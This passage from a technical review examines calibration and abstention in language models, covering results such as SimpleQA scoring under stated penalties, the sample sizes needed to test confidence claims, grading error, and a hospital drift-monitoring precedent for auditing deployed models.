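Zhang and colleagues came close to testing whether calibration survives later training. Their method replaces the confidence in the distillation target with the share of the model's own attempts that succeed. They trained Qwen3-8B on tool use and then on chemistry. Its ECE on chemistry was 0.126 with their method and 0.513 with ordinary distillation. But the method sets new confidence targets for whatever data it uses, so the result shows that developers can renew calibration at each stage, not that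 calibration lasts if they stop training it.

### Four frontier models under stated penalties

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, first with no mention of scoring and then with instructions that stated the reward for abstaining. The table shows the results without scoring instructions, followed by the scores when the prompt stated a threshold of t = 0.5. At that threshold, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and an abstention earns 0. The shares of wrong answers and abstentions were calculated from the published scores and may be off by a percentage point or two.

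| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at t = 0.5 | Same, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Without instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of the questions, and the other models rarely did. Stating the threshold improved every model's score. Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22 under the same penalty. With one exception, the models also abstained more each time the threshold rose, as they should.

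The models did not adjust enough to the threshold t. At t = 0.75 and t = 0.9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

The consistency check was an external filter. The model answered each question twice and judged whether the answers agreed, and if they didn't, the system replied "I don't know". When the prompt gave no scoring instructions, the check cut Gemini 3 Pro's errors from about 28% to 9% of questions, but also cut its right answers from 71% to 61%. With a 3-point penalty for each error, the check raises the model's score from about −0.13 to +0.34. The model could therefore supply some of the information needed to abstain well, but didn't use it when answering only once.

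Kalai and colleagues used default settings and did not equalise the cost of running the models, so the table is a poor basis for ranking them. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, and these results don't show whether those are better at choosing when to answer at high thresholds. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, so the scores are weak evidence of how models behave in subjects such as mathematics or programming.

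Stated confidence has shown a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues found that almost all the leading commercial and open models they compared on science questions were overconfident, including the more accurate ones. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, gives no credit for abstaining but reports calibration error separately. Kalai and colleagues note that most models on its leaderboard had a calibration error above 70%, when none answered more than 30% of the questions correctly.

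### What laboratories disclose

Kalai and colleagues cite two public documents that show how laboratories value abstention. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but doesn't specify how confident a model should be before it answers. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports a net score that adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. Under that rule, a model should expect to gain from answering only when its chance of being right is above 0.5.

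These documents describe intended behaviour and evaluation. Neither the ranking nor the net score shows whether a company rewards abstention or calibration during training. If a new model abstains more than its predecessor, outsiders can't tell from these measures alone whether a reward, different training examples or a hidden instruction caused the change. Tülu 3's published checkpoints allowed a stage-by-stage comparison, which is impossible when a developer releases only the finished model.

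### Search and tools

Deployed models can often look things up before they answer. Xie and colleagues tested five open models on TriviaQA with and without retrieved documents. The documents raised accuracy by 8 to 19 points and lowered every model's ECE, from a range of 0.18–0.41 to 0.12–0.24. Higher accuracy probably explains much of this improvement. But the documents slightly raised ECE, from 0.050 to 0.066, in the version of Qwen3-4B that they calibrated by supervised fine-tuning.

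Developers can also use a model's confidence to decide when it should search. Xie and colleagues had Qwen3-4B retrieve documents only if its confidence in a first answer fell below a threshold. In the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 raised the share of questions it searched for from 25% to only 31%, because its confidence was usually close to 0 or 1. In the calibrated version, the share rose from 2% to 84%. With a threshold of 0.7, that version searched for 58% of the questions and achieved 95% of the accuracy gain from always searching. These questions came from one of the tasks used to calibrate it.

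Retrieval creates another reason to abstain, because the documents may not contain the answer. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested three models fine-tuned to abstain. The two Trust-Align models, trained to answer only from the documents, declined about 90% of the questions that called for abstention, up from 36% and 57% before that training. But they attempted only about 43% of the answerable questions, and their accuracy fell by more than half. Abstain-R1 did better, declining 88% of the questions that called for abstention and attempting 73% of the answerable ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined the same share and attempted 79%. *DeclineCraft* concludes that this training moved the models along the existing trade-off between answering and abstaining without improving it.

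Models are also overconfident on tasks that require software tools. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B completed 65% of such tasks correctly, but its stated confidence averaged 97%. Training with RLCR gave a lower expected calibration error than standard reinforcement learning (0.175 compared with 0.304), but also lower accuracy (61.9% compared with 65.7%).

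## What evidence would show that calibration is durable

All the results so far come from testing a model at one moment, on questions that researchers chose. Someone who deploys the model needs to know whether its confidence will still match its accuracy next year, for other users and after an update.

Calibration is durable if confidence stays within a stated tolerance of accuracy, over a stated range of uses, through a stated list of changes. In symbols, for every use u, change c and confidence level q,

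$$\bigl|\Pr\nolimits_{u,c}(\text{right}\mid q)-q\bigr|\le \alpha(q)$$

The tolerance α can depend on the confidence level. A gap of 0.05 may not matter much at 60% confidence, but a model that states 99% confidence and is right 94% of the time makes six times as many errors as it claims. Before testing, the developer has to specify the tolerance, the uses the claim covers, and the changes under which calibration should hold. For example, the claim might be that the model stays calibrated on English questions about tax law under any rewording of the prompt and after one year of new legislation.

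A single ECE figure from the training domain can't show that calibration is durable. Finlay and colleagues compared two versions of one small model, and the version with slightly lower ECE in mathematics was much worse calibrated on SimpleQA. ECE also averages over all confidence levels, so it can be low even when a model is badly overconfident on some answers. If a model is perfectly calibrated on 95% of its answers but gives 99% confidence to the other 5%, all of which are wrong, its ECE is only about 0.05.

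### The tests and what would count as failure

Outsiders should choose the new domains after training has finished. Otherwise the developer may pick domains that resemble the training questions or that it has already used to tune the method. The outsiders should fix their list before seeing any results and report the results for every domain on it. A calibration gap beyond the tolerance in any domain within the stated range of uses counts as a failure.

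The number of domains matters as well as the number of questions. Suppose outsiders draw ten domains at random from a large pool and the model passes in all ten. The 95% upper bound on the share of the pool where it would fail is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%. To get the bound below 10%, outsiders would have to draw 29 domains and the model would have to pass in all of them. Most of the transfer experiments described so far used six or fewer domains.

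Within each domain, the testers should compare confidence with accuracy at each confidence level, separately for each kind of question and user. A model fails at a tolerance of 0.10 if the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time overall but only 75% of the time in languages other than English.

Models that abstain should be tested at thresholds not used in training. As the threshold rises, a model must not answer a larger share of questions, and it should not answer a question that it declined at a lower threshold. Moon treats these checks as necessary but not sufficient, and a model that always abstains would pass both. A model's accuracy on the questions it answers must therefore also exceed the threshold. If generation involves randomness, asking each question twice at the same threshold shows how often the model switches between answering and declining by chance.

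The testers should also reword the prompt, for example by paraphrasing the instructions, asking for a short reply, or describing the scoring as penalties instead of a threshold. Rewording may change the answers too, so they need to compare confidence with accuracy under each wording rather than just checking that confidence stays the same. The model fails if the gap between confidence and accuracy exceeds the tolerance under any ordinary wording, or if a harmless instruction stops it from abstaining, as a request for brevity did in Moon's experiment.

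Questions whose answers may have changed since training test whether a model's confidence reflects the age of its information. Suppose a fifth of the holders of some kind of office change each year and the model's information is a year old. The model can learn from its training data that such offices often change hands, but not which ones have changed since. Even if it reproduces every old answer correctly, only about 80% of its answers will still be right, so it fails the test if it states 99% confidence throughout.

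To test whether calibration survives further training, a developer can fine-tune copies of the calibrated model on several ordinary datasets, with no reward for confidence, and repeat all the other tests on each copy. Success on one dataset would not be enough, because *Confident in a Confidence Score* found that confidence measures shifted after fine-tuning partly for reasons unrelated to the quality of the answers, such as how close a question was to the tuning data. If calibration failed on any dataset of the kind customers are likely to use, the developer could claim it only for the model as released.

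A further control tests whether the model has learned about its own errors or only about which questions are generally hard. The usual test compares how well a model and an outsider predict the model's behaviour after learning from the same records. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) applied this test to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B and found that neither model predicted its own behaviour better than an outsider did.

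Moon's control can test whether calibration training teaches a model self-knowledge. One copy of the model trains on its own right and wrong answers, and another copy trains on a different model's. If both copies predict the original model's errors equally well, the claim that training taught self-knowledge fails. Their confidence may still be well calibrated, but confidence based on general difficulty would not be expected to change when an update changes what this particular model gets right.

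This comparison needs many questions. Ashuach and colleagues found that, over all their factual questions, a classifier using the model's own activations had only a small advantage over one using a numerical representation of the question from a general text-embedding model. Only the 20% to 25% of questions on which one model was right and the other wrong were informative, so a test with 500 of these would need 2,000 to 2,500 questions.

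### Baselines to beat

A model's confidence should have a better Brier score in the new domain than a constant confidence equal to its accuracy there. A developer wouldn't know that accuracy in advance, but could estimate it well with few labels. Estimating an accuracy ā from n labelled answers adds ā(1 − ā)/n to the expected Brier score, an increase of at most 0.0025 with 100 labels. Several of the trained models tested on SimpleQA did worse than a constant.

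For abstention, the baseline is a model that never answers, which scores zero. Testers should report the comparison with it at each threshold, because an average can hide differences. On NQ-Open, Terven and colleagues' learned selector beat the calibrated filter on average, but at t = 0.85 the selector scored −0.008 and the filter −0.002, both worse than never answering. At that threshold the filter released only one of 500 answers, and it was wrong.

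Recalibration with a few hundred labels from the new domain is a harder baseline to beat. Xiao and colleagues recalibrated their predictor on TriviaQA with 5% of the new data, roughly 700 labelled answers, and reduced the ECE from 0.105 to 0.031.

Even fewer labels may be enough to set a useful threshold. Moon recalibrated OLMo 3's P(True) on TriviaQA questions and tested it on a mixture of TriviaQA and PopQA. At t = 0.75, the external threshold scored −0.042 with 100 labels, +0.023 with 200 and +0.036 with 2,540, where always abstaining scores 0. If a specially trained model does no better in a new domain than a model without that training does with 200 labels, the training has saved the developer only the cost of those labels. That saving can still be worthwhile when a product covers hundreds of subjects or each label requires an expert.

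### How many labelled answers the tests need

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent answers is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

An accuracy of 0.9 measured on 100 answers has a standard error of 0.03, so the true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 0.84 to 0.96. A test of this size can't show that confidence is within 0.02 of accuracy.

Checking calibration takes the most answers at high confidence. As accuracy approaches 1, the standard error shrinks, but the difference worth detecting shrinks faster. The table shows how many answers it takes to detect, at two standard errors, that a model makes twice as many errors as its stated confidence implies.

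| Stated confidence | Actual accuracy | Answers needed | Errors expected if the claim is true | Errors expected at the actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 64 | 6 | 13 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 784 | 8 | 16 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 7,984 | 8 | 16 |

Each tenfold reduction in the claimed error rate raises the number of answers needed about tenfold.

To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 answers without an error, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. Even a model with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of passing this test. Allowing one error raises the required sample to 473 answers.

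Testing several groups takes many more answers than testing one. To be 95% sure that ten groups all have error rates below 1%, a tester needs 528 error-free answers from each, or 5,280 in total. High-confidence answers may also be rare. If they make up 5% of a model's output, a simple random sample must contain about 6,000 answers to include 300 of them, so the tester should sample from each confidence level separately.

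Small samples also inflate ECE, because chance differences between confidence and accuracy add to it whether they make the model look overconfident or underconfident. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is right about 80% of the time in each of ten bins. Its measured ECE will average about 0.10 with ten answers per bin and about 0.03 with 100.

Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, derives a general limit on estimates of calibration error. Let m be the number of labelled answers and ε the overall error rate, and let L limit how quickly the gap between confidence and accuracy can change as confidence changes. Apart from a constant and a logarithmic factor, the worst-case uncertainty is

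$$\left(\frac{L\varepsilon}{m}\right)^{1/3}$$

Because of the cube root, halving the uncertainty takes eight times as many labels. With L = 1, the formula gives 0.022 for the 14,042 questions of MMLU at a 15% error rate, and 0.136 for GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA, at a 50% error rate.

Wang's conclusion that better models are harder to audit depends on how the tolerance is set. If the tolerance has to be half the error rate, the formula gives about 800 labels at a 10% error rate and 80,000 at 1%. With a fixed tolerance, auditing a more accurate model takes fewer labels.

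Testers can detect large differences with much smaller samples than this worst case suggests. In one comparison in *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026), about 750 labelled answers were enough to show that a pretrained model had a lower ECE than its instruction-tuned version. Testers can further reduce the number of labels they need by choosing which confidence levels to sample as results come in. When Wang simulated this on MMLU with 2,000 labels, the estimates of calibration error for three models were off by 0.008 to 0.009.

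Sampling more answers to the same question doesn't replace testing new ones. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) samples 100 answers per question, which gives a stable estimate of how often the model gets that question right but no information about other questions. Ten questions about one document may also share a source of error, so they can provide less evidence than ten independent questions.

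### How grading errors limit the test

A larger sample reduces sampling error but not grading error. Suppose a model's answers at 99% confidence are right 99% of the time, but the grader rejects 2% of right answers. Measured accuracy will be about 97%, however large the sample. Wrongly accepted answers have less effect because so few answers are wrong. A grader that accepts one in five wrong answers would raise measured accuracy only from 99% to 99.2%.

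People should recheck every high-confidence answer that the grader marked wrong. A sample of 800 may contain only a few dozen such answers. Terven and colleagues' reviewer found many answers that the automatic grader had wrongly rejected, but confirmed all 64 that it had accepted.

Moon compared graders' verdicts on 240 replies with labels from a blind review. A language-model grader agreed with 97.1% of the labels and a rule-based grader with 83.8%. Even the language-model grader is too inaccurate to verify a 99% claim on its own. Small grading errors also matter when two methods score almost the same. Changing the grades of two or three replies per model would have erased the external threshold's average advantage over the prompted models at t = 0.75 and 0.9.

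A language-model grader may also make the same mistakes as the answering model and so accept most of its confident errors. Rechecking only rejected answers would miss these errors, so someone also has to check a random sample of accepted answers against reliable sources.

### A precedent in hospitals

Hospitals use models that predict risks such as sepsis, and can later compare the predictions with what happened to patients. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four such systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Each made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions. During this time, nobody changed the models, their input definitions or their decision thresholds.

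Kopanitsa measured calibration by its slope, which shows whether predictions are spread out by the right amount. *Perioperative risk scores* explains that a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. One calculates the slope by fitting the outcomes to the log odds of the predicted risks. If a model has a slope of 0.71 and no other error, a predicted risk of 90% corresponds to a real risk of 83%, and a predicted 10% to a real 17%.

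| System | AUROC before deployment | First six months | Later | Slope before deployment | First six months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis from laboratory data | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Outcome risk from scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

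In the deterioration and sepsis systems, the calibration slope fell by 0.13 within six months, while AUROC fell by only 0.01. A hospital that monitored only discrimination, meaning how well the models ranked patients, would have noticed the problem late. The system for scans lost more discrimination than the others, but its slope fell less than those of the deterioration and sepsis systems.

Missing inputs, late data and changes in which inputs were available were more closely associated with the falling slopes than changes in patient demographics were. The study was observational and covered one organisation, so it doesn't prove that these problems caused the drift. They were still useful as early warning signs because staff could see them immediately, while outcomes took one to three days to arrive for the deterioration system and two to eight weeks for the diagnostic one.

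### How monitoring and refitting work

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, tested a maintenance procedure on records of 1.74 million operations at US veterans' hospitals. They trained models on cases from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then evaluated the models every quarter on cases from 2014 to 2023.

A program kept an up-to-date curve relating predicted to observed risk. When calibration errors grew, a drift detector raised an alert and selected a window of recent cases. A statistical test then determined the smallest update those cases justified: none, a constant shift in all predictions on the log-odds scale, a shift plus a change in slope, or a more flexible curve. Over the ten years, the program recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

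These updates stabilised or restored calibration in the whole population, but some differences between groups remained. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell faster for Black patients than for White patients, and updating improved accuracy for both groups without closing the gap. An audit therefore has to check groups separately even after a successful recalibration.

*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* used a simpler rule for COVID-19 patients in New York City. It measured calibration error over a window of 2,000 patients, which advanced 500 patients at a time, and updated the model when the error exceeded a fixed limit. The updated models stayed calibrated through several waves of the pandemic and always outperformed their original versions.

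Recalibrating a model is often enough, without refitting all of it. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that full refitting never did better than recalibration and often needed far more data, because it estimates more parameters.

### Auditing a deployed language model

A language model's developer could follow the same procedure with a sample of the model's answers. Suppose auditors divide answers into four confidence bands and grade 300 from each band every month. In a band where about 90% of answers are right, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points, so they could detect a gap of about 3.5 points between confidence and accuracy. A gap that size would be too coarse a measure for answers given with 99% confidence, so the top band needs a larger sample. To estimate calibration over all use, the auditors would weight each band by its share of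 the model's answers.

The graders should not see the model's confidence. If the system withholds answers below a threshold, the graders should also grade some of the withheld answers, because otherwise they can't tell whether it has become too cautious. User complaints don't replace a random sample, since people rarely report a confident error they haven't noticed.

Between audits, the developer can monitor signals that require no grading, such as the mix of subjects and languages, the abstention rate, average confidence and the share of failed searches. A sudden change in these is a reason to grade an extra sample, but they can't measure calibration by themselves. Wang proves that, in the worst case, no method can measure calibration without correct answers to compare with, because the same questions, answers and confidence levels can occur with very different accuracies. This also applies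 to a language-model judge that sees only the questions and answers. A judge that checks reliable sources can supply real labels, though it can make mistakes.

How to repair calibration depends on what has changed. If confidence still mostly ranks correct answers above incorrect ones but is too high, the developer can refit the recalibration on part of the graded sample and test it on the rest. If AUROC, which measures that ranking, has fallen, the developer has to improve the scorer or train the model further.

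An audit result is also valid only for a limited time, which Wang estimates by dividing the tolerance by the rate of drift. If calibration error can rise by another 0.03 before it exceeds the limit, and it is rising by 0.01 a month, the result stays valid for about three months. A new model version or a rewritten system prompt could raise the error by that much in a day, so either should trigger a new audit.

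The developer should publish a record of every refit alongside the audit results. If a system stays within its tolerance for a year only because someone recalibrates it each month, users can rely on the maintained system, but the model's own calibration has not lasted. To show that it lasts, the auditors also need to score the original, uncorrected confidence against the same graded answers.
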